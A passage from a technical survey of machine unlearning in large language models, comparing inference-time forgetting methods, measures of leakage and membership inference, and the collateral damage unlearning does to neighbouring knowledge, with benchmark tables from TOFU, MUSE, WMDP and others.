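Inference-time methods change how the model answers without changing its weights. In-context unlearning does this by placing examples in the prompt before the user's question, first the ones to be forgotten, with altered labels or answers, and then retained ones with correct labels. In the classification experiments that Xu and colleagues review, this made the model less confident about the targeted examples without lowering test accuracy. The developer doesn't need access to the weights, but has to keep the data it was asked to forget and include it in every prompt.

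A soft prompt replaces written examples with trained vectors. A model turns each token into a vector before the first layer, and a developer can place extra vectors that correspond to no words before those of the user's text. Training adjusts these extra vectors using a forget term and a retain term, while the model's weights stay frozen. A soft prompt takes less space than a list of examples, but its effect disappears when someone runs the model without it.

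Another approach, ECO, uses a classifier to flag prompts about the forgotten subject and then corrupts their vectors. Merchant and Levy find such filters coarse because they are either on or off. In their test on TOFU, ECO reduced utility to 62% of its original level.

### Steering with two small models

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, adjust the probabilities of the next token instead. They start with a small model that has not seen the forget set, then fine-tune one copy on the forget set and another on the retain set. Whenever the large model is about to write a token y, they compute

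log P_new(y) = log P(y) − α · [log A_forget(y) − log A_retain(y)]

and rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to one. P is the large model's probability, and the two A's are those of the small models.

Suppose the large model is completing a sentence about the pharmacist's shop and gives "bankrupt" a probability of 0.60 and "online" 0.10. One small model gives "bankrupt" 0.50 and the other gives it 0.05, while both give "online" 0.10. With α = 1, "bankrupt" falls to 0.60 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.06 before rescaling, while "online" stays at 0.10 and becomes the more likely word. The small models' probabilities should mostly match on unrelated text, so the large model's output changes little there.

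Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that this method exactly reproduces a retrained large model if, for every token, the difference between the small models is proportional to the difference the forget set made to the large model. They acknowledge that strict proportionality is unlikely in practice.

The largest test in the UCD paper used Llama-2-70B on TOFU's 10% split, with two 13-billion-weight models as the small pair. NPO ran out of memory on one machine with eight H200 graphics processors. UCD ran on the same hardware and came close to the retrained model on forgetting. Its utility was about 62%, compared with about 45% for the retrained model.

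UCD's advantage over the retrained model on utility should raise some suspicion. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that contrastive decoding improves text in general, but the retrained model may simply have been weak. In their 13-billion-weight experiments, it had a ROUGE score of 0.41 on the retained authors and 0.40 on the forgotten ones, so it had apparently learned very little about the authors it was trained on. The seven-billion-weight reference model in McKinney and colleagues' rerun scored 0.98 on retained authors. UCD's small models may have learned the retained authors better and passed some of that knowledge on to UCD's answers.

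The results on MUSE's news articles are more convincing. UCD scored 36 on questions about the forgotten articles and 44 on retained knowledge, compared with 38 and 46 for the retrained model. However, the results depended on α. With α = 0.5, the membership test still detected the forgotten articles almost perfectly, while with α = 1 its score was close to the retrained model's.

Merchant and Levy use the same formula and also test a simpler rule that blocks the k tokens on which the small models disagree most. The table gives their scores on TOFU's 10% split for the eight-billion-weight model, with one-billion-weight models as the small pair. Higher is better in every column, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

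| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, formula | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, blocking | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| SimNPO | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The formula comes very close to the retrained model on all three measures. Blocking has the highest overall score only because the benchmark gives higher scores to methods that forget more than the retrained model does. The ranking of the other methods is less certain, since Xu and colleagues note that Dorna and colleagues' comparison puts SimNPO above RMU. In both comparisons, RMU forgets more and loses more utility.

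A developer may also lack the small models that these tests use. One of those in the TOFU experiment is itself a reference model. For facts from pretraining, a suitable small model must never have been trained on the forget set. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out MUSE's Harry Potter half because they could not obtain such a model. Merchant and Levy's overall TOFU score fell to between 0.44 and 0.59, below NPO's, when they used small models from other families, which split text into tokens differently. The method was also less effective against word-for-word recitation than against questions.

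### The case for and against filters

The strongest practical argument for filters is that the large model needs no training. Suriyakumar and colleagues needed only two L40s, a much smaller kind of graphics processor, to prepare UCD for Llama-2-70B. A developer can also remove a filter immediately if an unlearning request turns out to be mistaken, or use it for a single job. For example, Merchant and Levy describe testing a trading strategy on 2008 with a model that must not know about the financial crisis.

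Running the small models alongside the large one adds computation to every answer, which offsets some of the saving. Two small models with n weights each add about 2n/N to the computation of a large model with N weights, or 20% for two one-billion-weight models beside a ten-billion-weight one. Merchant and Levy found that this usually adds less than 0.1% to the waiting time if the models run in parallel, but the small models still need extra hardware. UCD required four H200s to answer questions with Llama-2-70B, whereas a model unlearned with NPO would have needed one.

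The more serious objection is that the original weights still contain the fact. Merchant and Levy argue that many erasure and copyright requests do not require changing the weights. Their argument is plausible when people can reach the model only through the developer's service. It fails if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, because anyone with the weights can then run the model without the filter. Suriyakumar and colleagues themselves warn against presenting UCD as permanent deletion. The developer also has to keep a small model trained specifically on the text it was asked to remove.

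Filters can also accumulate. If each request adds 100 tokens to a prompt, 10,000 requests add a million tokens to every question. Xu and colleagues describe O³, a method for repeated requests that uses added weights and a detector that controls when they are active, which takes extra storage and computation. UCD and Divergence Decoding can cover many requests with one pair of small models, but the developer has to update the pair as requests arrive. Merchant and Levy found no clear deterioration on MUSE's test of successive requests, but the test has four batches, far fewer than a popular chatbot might receive.

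Merchant and Levy also train the large model to imitate its own filtered answers on the forget set, so that it no longer needs the small models. This version scored 0.73 overall on TOFU, below the filter's 0.78 but above all the other weight-changing methods they tested. Unlike the filter, it requires training the large model. By their formula, the filter uses less compute overall only until the model has processed about 13 million tokens, assuming a large model of eight billion weights, small models of one billion each, and ten passes over a forget set of 100,000 tokens.

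## How forgetting is measured, and which measures hold up

Rankings of unlearning methods depend on a few measures, which can give the same model very different scores. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn an article about a pharmacist, then asks it what happened to her in 2009. The true answer is "She went bankrupt in 2009", counted here as five tokens. The model has a 0.55 probability of beginning with "I", after which it writes "I have no information about that", and a 0.45 probability of beginning with "She". After "She", it gives each of the other four tokens of the true answer a probability of 0.98.

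| Measure | What it computes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | Longest word sequence that the model's answer shares with the true one, as a share of the true one | 0 |
| Exact memorization | Share of the true answer's tokens that are the model's top choice, given the true tokens before them | 0.8 |
| Extraction strength | 1 minus the share of the true answer that someone must supply before the model completes the rest exactly | 0.8 |
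| Answer probability | Probability of the true answer, corrected for length as in the truth ratio | 0.84 |

Benchmarks usually use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. With this method, this model outputs a statement that it has no information, so its ROUGE score is 0 and the fact appears to be gone. But the probability of the whole true answer is 0.45 × 0.98⁴, or about 0.42. Since chatbots normally sample tokens by probability, a user would see the true answer about two times in five.

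The other measures have weaknesses too. Answer probability covers only one wording, and the model may be more likely to state the fact in another. Exact memorization counts ordinary words as well, so a model that predicts "abroad" instead of "bankrupt" but gets the other four tokens right still scores 0.8, although the fact is gone. Extraction strength is 0.4 in that case because the model needs the first three tokens to complete the rest correctly. This score depends entirely on the position of the last wrong token, so a model that gets only the final token wrong scores zero.

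Some researchers compare the meaning of the model's answer with that of the correct one. Cosine similarity measures the angle between vectors that represent the two answers. An entailment score comes from a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, and some studies use a language model as the judge. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tried all of these on TOFU's question about Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. The wrong answer "fantasy" scored 0.83 on cosine similarity, about as high as on ROUGE, but zero on entailment and with the language-model judge.

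### Asking more than once

Greedy decoding misses answers that the model outputs only occasionally. If the true answer appears with a probability of 0.05 per sample, it is probably not the greedy answer, but it has a 0.92 chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of appearing at least once in 50 samples.

Once an unlearned model produces one unlikely token of a forgotten answer, the rest can become likely. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 500 answers from an unlearned model to a question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" a probability of only 0.18. Once it had written that digit, the later tokens of the price had probabilities between 0.64 and 0.86. These figures seem to be averages over just two leaking answers, so they illustrate the effect but are weak evidence of its usual size.

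Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed drawing many answers and calculating an upper limit on the leakage rate. If an answer either leaks or does not, the limit is a standard confidence bound for a proportion. When none of n answers leaks, it simplifies to

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With α = 0.05, 50 clean answers show only that the rate is below about 6%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. For scores between 0 and 1, such as ROUGE, a similar bound limits the probability that the next answer will score above any chosen level.

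They applied the first bound to the "Who's Harry Potter" model, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. With greedy decoding, unlearning appeared to have worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on leakage was above 10%, though the actual rates may be lower. They also drew 1,024 answers to a TOFU question from each model and found that methods with identical greedy scores could have very different spreads of ROUGE scores. For everyday development, they suggest a simpler score, the mean leakage plus twice its standard deviation.

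Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how leakage grows with persistence. Their score, leak@k, is the expected value of the highest-scoring answer among k samples. For a score that is either 0 or 1, they draw n answers, count the number c that leak, and estimate

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no leak. This makes better use of the samples than drawing k answers once and taking the worst. The table gives their results for TOFU's 10% split, using a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, 200 answers per question and the entailment score.

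| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Reference model | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| NPO with entropy term | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

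The entropy term, Scholten and colleagues' remedy, trains the model to give less varied answers about the forget set, but it did not reduce leakage here. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that ranks the two training goals instead of adding them up. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

The most informative row is the reference model's. This model was not trained on the forgotten authors, yet it produced a right answer to 62% of the questions at least once in 128 attempts. In a similar test on MUSE's news articles, the question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the reference model produced the correct number, 669, within 64 samples. A right answer is therefore not always a leak, and only the excess over the reference model is evidence of remaining knowledge. By this standard,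 NPO leaks moderately, while RULE forgets far too much. RULE almost never produces a right answer in 128 attempts, so it behaves unlike a model that was never trained on the data, though Reisizadeh and colleagues present its near-zero score as a success.

Near-zero leakage can also come from a broken model. On WMDP's biology questions, a model trained with NPO leaked nothing in free-form answers because it produced gibberish. When given "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as an extra multiple-choice option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time.

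Average leakage hides most of the effect of sampling, because increases on some questions offset decreases on others. On TOFU, a model unlearned with NPO gave the right answer to 19% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding now leaked in 10.7% of samples on average, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many chatbots use a setting called top-p, which restricts each choice of token to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant no matter how many answers the researchers sampled, even at a high temperature, which makes the token probabilities more even. A company could limit leakage this way in a chatbot it runs, but not when users run the model themselves.

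### Telling whether a text was in the training data

Even if a model answers every question as the reference model would, the probabilities it gives to a text may still reveal that the text was in its training data. Membership inference tests are used to check for this. The simplest, called LOSS, uses the model's loss on the text, which tends to be lower for text it has trained on. ZLib divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it. Min-K uses only the least probable tokens, and Min-K++ also takes into account how the model spreads probability over the alternatives to each token.

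Researchers evaluate these tests on pairs of texts, one from the forget set and one that no model has seen. MUSE turns the result into a score called PrivLeak:

PrivLeak = 100% × (AUC_unlearned − AUC_reference) / AUC_reference

Here AUC is the share of pairs in which the forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than the unseen one. If the reference model has an AUC of 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.05 scores −90%, which means the forgotten texts still look more familiar to it than unseen ones in most pairs. An AUC of 0.95 scores +90%, a sign that the model has over-forgotten. The formula uses a reference model instead of assuming a baseline of 0.5 because, as Dorna and colleagues explain, it is hard to find unseen texts that otherwise match the forgotten ones.

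A PrivLeak of zero can result from two errors that cancel out. If half of the forgotten texts look more familiar than any unseen text and the other half look less familiar, the AUC is exactly 0.5.

### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures of forgetting on models whose knowledge they could control. They used TOFU's 10% split and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

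A faithful measure should separate models that have learned the facts from models that have not. The researchers trained 30 models on the forgotten authors, using the original questions and answers, paraphrased answers, or biographies containing the same facts. They trained another 30 without these facts, some only on the retain set and others also on biographies of real celebrities or wrong answers about the forgotten authors. Within each group, they varied the learning rate and the length of training. A measure's faithfulness is its AUC for telling the two groups apart.

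A robust measure should also not declare a fact forgotten when it is easy to bring back. To test this, the researchers took about 400 models unlearned with eight methods and applied two treatments:

- They trained each model on the forget set for one pass and compared the rise in its score with the rise for a reference model given the same training. If the reference model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the measure gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
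- They stored the weights in 4 bits each (quantization), which adds no information about the authors. If a model's knowledge score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the measure gets 0.5.

Both results have a maximum of 1. The researchers excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that did not qualify as unlearned under the measure being tested. They took the harmonic mean of the two robustness scores, then the harmonic mean of that result and the faithfulness score. A measure that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust but useless, and the harmonic mean prevents it from ranking well.

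Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, later repeated the exercise with 150 unlearned models and 20 measures. The table's last column gives their overall scores, and the others give those of Dorna and colleagues. "Jailbreak ROUGE" is the ROUGE score when the prompt ends with "Sure, here is the answer:".

| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall | Overall in 2026 |
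|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability, paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Membership: ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
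| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Membership: Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Membership: LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Membership: Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Extraction strength ranked first in 2025, and in 2026 it was still the best measure that uses only a model's outputs. The truth ratio was the most faithful of the 12 measures in 2025 but did badly under relearning. It works well for detecting whether a model has ever learned the facts, but many unlearned models that pass it relearn them much faster than the reference model does.

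The membership tests were faithful but fragile, although it is less clear how much quantization affects them. Three of the four had robustness scores between 0.48 and 0.56 under quantization in 2025, but all four scored between 0.88 and 0.94 in 2026. Lee, Kim and Jo had changed the formula because the original penalises only a rise in a measure's value, and quantization can also cause a fall. A quantized model may write worse, which lowers ROUGE regardless of what information it retains. Their formula penalises changes in both directions but penalises large rises less, giving 0.67 instead of 0.5 when the value doubles. That explains only part of the difference, and the rest may come from the different sets of unlearned models. Under relearning, these tests scored poorly in both studies, between 0.40 and 0.59.

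Both studies used the same small model and the same TOFU split. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, tested 13 measures on models that take both images and text, and found BLEU the most reliable overall. BLEU counts how many of the short word sequences in the model's answer also appear in the correct one, so it is similar to ROUGE, which did poorly on TOFU. The best measure therefore seems to depend on the benchmark and the kind of model.

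### How the method that forgets most can rank last

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU, using three scores. The forgetting score combines extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer, each reversed so that a higher number means less knowledge. The privacy score measures how close the model comes to the reference model on the four membership tests. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors.

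The table gives the harmonic mean of all three scores and, for comparison, of forgetting and utility alone. "I don't know" training appears in two versions, one with the ordinary loss and one with the DPO loss. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the logits of the tokens to be forgotten lowered.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
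| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know", ordinary loss | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", DPO loss | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
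| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The reference model's forgetting score is 0.31, because much of an answer is predictable without the facts. An unlearned model should therefore also score about 0.31. SimNPO comes within 0.01 of this and has the highest overall score of the eight methods. Gradient difference scores 0.97 because the model it produces can no longer predict even the parts of an answer that don't depend on the facts. This over-forgetting makes the passages easy for a membership test to identify, so the privacy score falls almost to zero.

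Leaving out privacy nearly reverses the ranking. Gradient difference moves from last place to first, and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. Six methods also score higher than the reference model, which never saw the data and represents the ideal result. The harmonic mean of its two scores is 0.47, though Dorna and colleagues print 0.58, apparently carried over from the other ranking. Since the reference model comes seventh, this scoring rule rewards something other than resemblance to it.

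The harmonic mean also lets one very low score pull down the total. NPO and AltPO preserve nearly all of the model's utility, but their privacy score of 0.06 puts them level with the ordinary-loss version of "I don't know" training, which barely forgets anything. Chen and colleagues compared ten methods for image-and-text models on forgetting, utility and robustness, and gradient difference tied for first. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting several kinds of evidence separately instead of a single total, and setting the pass marks before running the tests.

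Model selection probably affected the ranking too. For each method, Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials with different settings and kept the version with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out of the selection because a real developer would have no reference model to measure it with. The selection therefore favoured versions that forget too much, and the final ranking penalised them for it. A gentler version of NPO or AltPO might have scored much better. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that model selection can significantly change the ranking, and say the field has no agreed rule for which measures to use in selection and which in the final evaluation.

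### Measures that look inside the model

A model's outputs may change while its activations still carry the fact. Lee, Kim and Jo test for this by copying activations from one model into another:

1. Run the original model, which knows the fact, and record the log probability of the true answer.
2. Replace the activations at one layer with those of the reference model, and measure how far the log probability falls.
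3. Repeat this with activations from the unlearned model, and divide the second fall by the first.

If the reference model's activations lower the log probability by 2 and the unlearned model's by only 0.5, the result for that layer is 0.25, which means the original model can still recover most of the knowledge from it. The Unlearning Depth Score averages these results over the layers that matter for the fact, giving more weight to layers where the reference model causes a larger fall. The score runs from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it has been erased to the level of the reference model. Models trained without a tenth or a half of the forgotten authors scored 0.15 and 0.50. In the researchers' own comparison of 20 measures, it ranked first, with 0.95 overall. Like PrivLeak, it requires a reference model.

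TRIAGE, a framework that Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) introduced in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, does without one. It compares the model before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forget set, neighbouring material that should stay, and general text. Its main measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, starts from the sensitivity of each weight θᵢ:

Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

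A weight has a high value if a small change to it would strongly affect the loss on those texts. The list of all these values is F, and the shift caused by unlearning is

ΔCoFi = 100% × ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

A companion measure, CHess, tracks changes in the curvature of the loss. Ataee and Triantafillou use CoFi to sort the results of unlearning into four classes:

- "No-op" means that the shift is below 1.5% on all three kinds of text.
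- "Globally destructive" means that general text shifts at least three-quarters as much as the more affected of the other two.
- "Partially localized" means that the forget set shifts more than the neighbouring material.
- "Collateral dominant" means that the neighbouring material shifts at least as much as the forget set.

The table shows one method from each class, plus NPO, on WMDP with Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy columns give the percentage of its multiple-choice accuracy that the model lost on hazardous questions and on ordinary questions about virology, biology and computer security. The last column gives the factor by which perplexity rose on neighbouring text.

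| Method | CoFi: forget | CoFi: neighbouring | CoFi: general | Accuracy lost: forget | Accuracy lost: neighbouring | Perplexity: neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate (no-op) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| RMU (partially localized) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 48.4 | 27.9 | 10² |
| NPO (collateral dominant) | 6.1 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10³⁰ |
| DPO (collateral dominant) | 7.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 10²⁸ |
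| Gradient difference (destructive) | 2.8 | 4.7 | 11.4 | 55.1 | 59.0 | 10⁷⁰ |

CoFi and accuracy agree at the extremes. Methods that barely change the model have little effect on accuracy, and those that strongly change it on general text also severely reduce general accuracy. The two measures disagree on whether a method affects its target more than neighbouring knowledge. By accuracy, NPO and DPO damage hazardous knowledge more than neighbouring knowledge, but by CoFi they affect neighbouring knowledge more. Across 12 methods, the gap between target and neighbouring knowledge in CoFi is almost uncorrelated with the same gap in accuracy (r = −0.13).

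Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether CoFi detects harmless internal changes or the accuracy tests miss real damage. Their perplexity figures support the second explanation, at least for NPO and DPO. A model whose perplexity on ordinary biology or security text has risen by a factor of 10²⁸ can hardly write about those subjects, even if it can still answer four-option multiple-choice questions about them correctly.

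CoFi is less convincing as a test of precise targeting. RMU is the only one of the 12 methods that counts as partially localized on this model, and the confidence intervals for its two shifts overlap. RMU is also classed as a no-op on Qwen3-32B but as collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. On TOFU, most shifts are close to zero. CoFi can't distinguish whether this is because a method failed or because removing a few lightly learned biographies could require only a small change.

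A large shift on the forget set does not prove removal either. When Ataee and Triantafillou briefly retrained 11 of the unlearned models, those with larger shifts tended to regain more of the lost accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). RMU regained 27 percentage points even though its change was comparatively selective.

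## How unlearning damages other knowledge

In the TRIAGE tests, NPO and DPO changed a model more on neighbouring biology and security text than on the hazardous text. Much of this damage occurs because different facts rely on the same activations inside the model, so training against one answer also changes others. A retain set mainly protects knowledge similar to its examples.

### Why neighbouring facts change too

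*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) gives the example of unlearning the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the tendency to name something after "is". In their measurements, unlearning this sentence also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

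The arithmetic of a single training step explains this. Inside a layer, a weight matrix W multiplies an activation a. Training computes a gradient g, the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to raise the loss on "Paris". For one token, gradient ascent changes the matrix by

ΔW = η · g aᵀ

where η is the step size. If the Madrid sentence has activation a′ and gradient g′, its loss rises by approximately

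η · (a · a′) · (g · g′)

The products in brackets are large when two vectors point the same way, so the Madrid sentence is largely unaffected only if one of the products is close to zero. The 84% is the cosine similarity between the updates for the two sentences. For a single token, this equals the cosine similarity of the activations times that of the gradients, so values of 0.95 and 0.88, for example, would give 0.84.

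Training on a retained example also changes the weights through products of activations and gradients, so it mainly corrects changes in the directions that its own activations and gradients share. To protect a sentence about Madrid while unlearning a fact about Paris, Sondej and Yang used a sentence about Rome to find the rows and columns of the update that were likely to do harm, and deleted them. This reduced the disruption to the Madrid sentence from 33% to 5% of the desired effect on a reworded Paris sentence.

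Their full method, CIR, removes the directions most common across the forget texts from both vectors before computing the update. They report that it damaged performance on general text 30 times less than older methods when removing hazardous knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B. This ratio seems to come from the stopping rules, which allowed the loss on Wikipedia text to rise by 0.1% for CIR and 3% for the others. When the older methods were also limited to 0.1%, none lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one percentage point, which is more telling than the ratio.

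The overlap also differs between models. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models with 254 million weights each on the same Wikipedia text. They let biology articles change only a small group of weights for a share of the training that ranged from none to all across the six models. The larger this share was, the more a model's activations on biology differed from its activations on other subjects. They then made all six models unlearn biology.

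When the models had forgotten equal amounts, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on retained subjects as the ordinary model, with both RMU and a form of gradient ascent. With a third method, the ordinary model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped. Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and were not in the retain data, than in the retained subjects. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models, but the data and the unlearning methods cannot explain the difference.

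Distance from the forget set also matters within a single model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning damaged answers to retained questions more when their activations were closer to those of the forget set. It proposes sampling these near neighbours more often during unlearning. *PreUnlearn* estimates the damage before unlearning, at three distances from a proposed forget set. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) uses the links between facts to predict what will survive unlearning, with an AUC of up to 0.834.

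### Joining forgotten and retained questions

Most benchmarks test forgotten and retained facts in separate questions. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this design in 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024. A method can then score well if the model learns to tell the two kinds of question apart. They tested this by making small changes to the questions that should not affect a properly unlearned model.

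In one test on TOFU, a question about a forgotten author was joined to one about a retained author. The reference model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained by preference optimisation to say that it did not know refused the whole request. The prompt filter ECO let the request through, and both questions were answered correctly, although the first should have been failed. Both methods had done well on retained questions asked alone. Gradient ascent was much more stable, but its score on retained questions was lower to begin with.

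One test of unlearning on WMDP replaced a wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. The right answer was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better than on the unmodified questions. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by 28 percentage points, to near the level of guessing. Adding latent adversarial training, a technique intended to make RMU more robust, made the drop even larger. A term from the forget set apparently triggered RMU's scrambling even in harmless questions.

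Thaker and colleagues also show that a simple filter can score highly on TOFU. The filter replaces the answer with an apology when it finds a forgotten author's name. It handled at least 99.7% of the forgotten questions and all of the retained ones. On WMDP, an early version of ECO relied on the word "college" in the heading that the test software added to retained questions. Without the heading, its classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance.

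*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, including Thaker, 2025) turned these tests into a benchmark covering TOFU, Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU. It measured how much of the original model's answer to a retained question reappeared in the unlearned model's answer, first with the question alone and then with a forgotten question joined to it. The table gives ROUGE-L recall for two of the five methods.

| Forgotten subject | Gradient ascent: alone | Gradient ascent: joined | NPO: alone | NPO: joined |
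|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Famous people (RWKU) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Scores fell by half or more, but unlearning may not be the only cause. Hu and colleagues don't report how well the original model reproduces its own answers when the questions are joined. In one of their examples, the original model explains Euler's theorem in almost entirely different words when the question is joined to another, so it would have scored poorly too. The evidence from the swapped options is stronger because the original model was also tested on them.

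*BLUR* also shows that the earlier finding about those options doesn't hold for every unlearning method. Inserting a term from the forget set as a wrong answer lowered RMU's accuracy from 0.61 to 0.50 but barely affected gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. Hu and colleagues suggest that the latter three methods make such terms improbable, and so easier to reject. Across the benchmark, simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones.

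### How retain data and test data shape the result

*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced KnowUnDo, a benchmark that tests whether an unlearning method removes too much knowledge about a subject. Its privacy half uses invented authors. The model must forget each author's parents, email and home address, but keep the name, genre, birth details and awards. Its copyright half uses 30 real books, which the model should no longer rewrite or extend but should still review and recommend.

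The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama-2-7B on the privacy half. Gradient difference appears twice because it was run with two sets of retain data, one of retained facts about the same authors and one of unrelated text. MemFlex, Tian and colleagues' method, trains only the parts of the model where the gradient for forgetting is large and points in a different direction from the gradient for retained facts.

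| Method | Private facts forgotten | Public facts kept | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 100 | 44.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.6 | 2.5 | 30.3 |
| Gradient difference, same authors | 90.4 | 66.0 | 41.5 |
| Gradient difference, unrelated text | 97.7 | 2.4 | 41.5 |
| MemFlex | 83.0 | 81.8 | 42.8 |

Changing the retain data reduced the share of public facts kept from 66% to 2.4%, but the average score on general benchmarks stayed at 41.5. A developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed that the second model had lost almost everything it should have known about these authors.

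Similar retain data did not always protect other knowledge. When Tian and colleagues used the same facts with a KL penalty instead of ordinary training, the model kept only 2.3% of the public facts, although this combination preserved 64% on the copyright half. Protection could also depend on the prompt's wording. With gradient difference, adding text such as "You are a helpful assistant" before the question caused a large drop in performance and nonsensical answers, even when the retain data covered the same authors, while MemFlex was more stable.

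The forgotten document may also contain facts that the model should keep because other documents state them. The pharmacist's street may appear both in the 2009 article and in a business directory. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with 120 invented professors described in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a news report. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document describes another 12 who appear in no other. The model must forget one document but keep the 60 shared profiles, which are also in the other four.

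The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns are ROUGE-L scores on questions about the professors, and the last is the average score on six general benchmarks.

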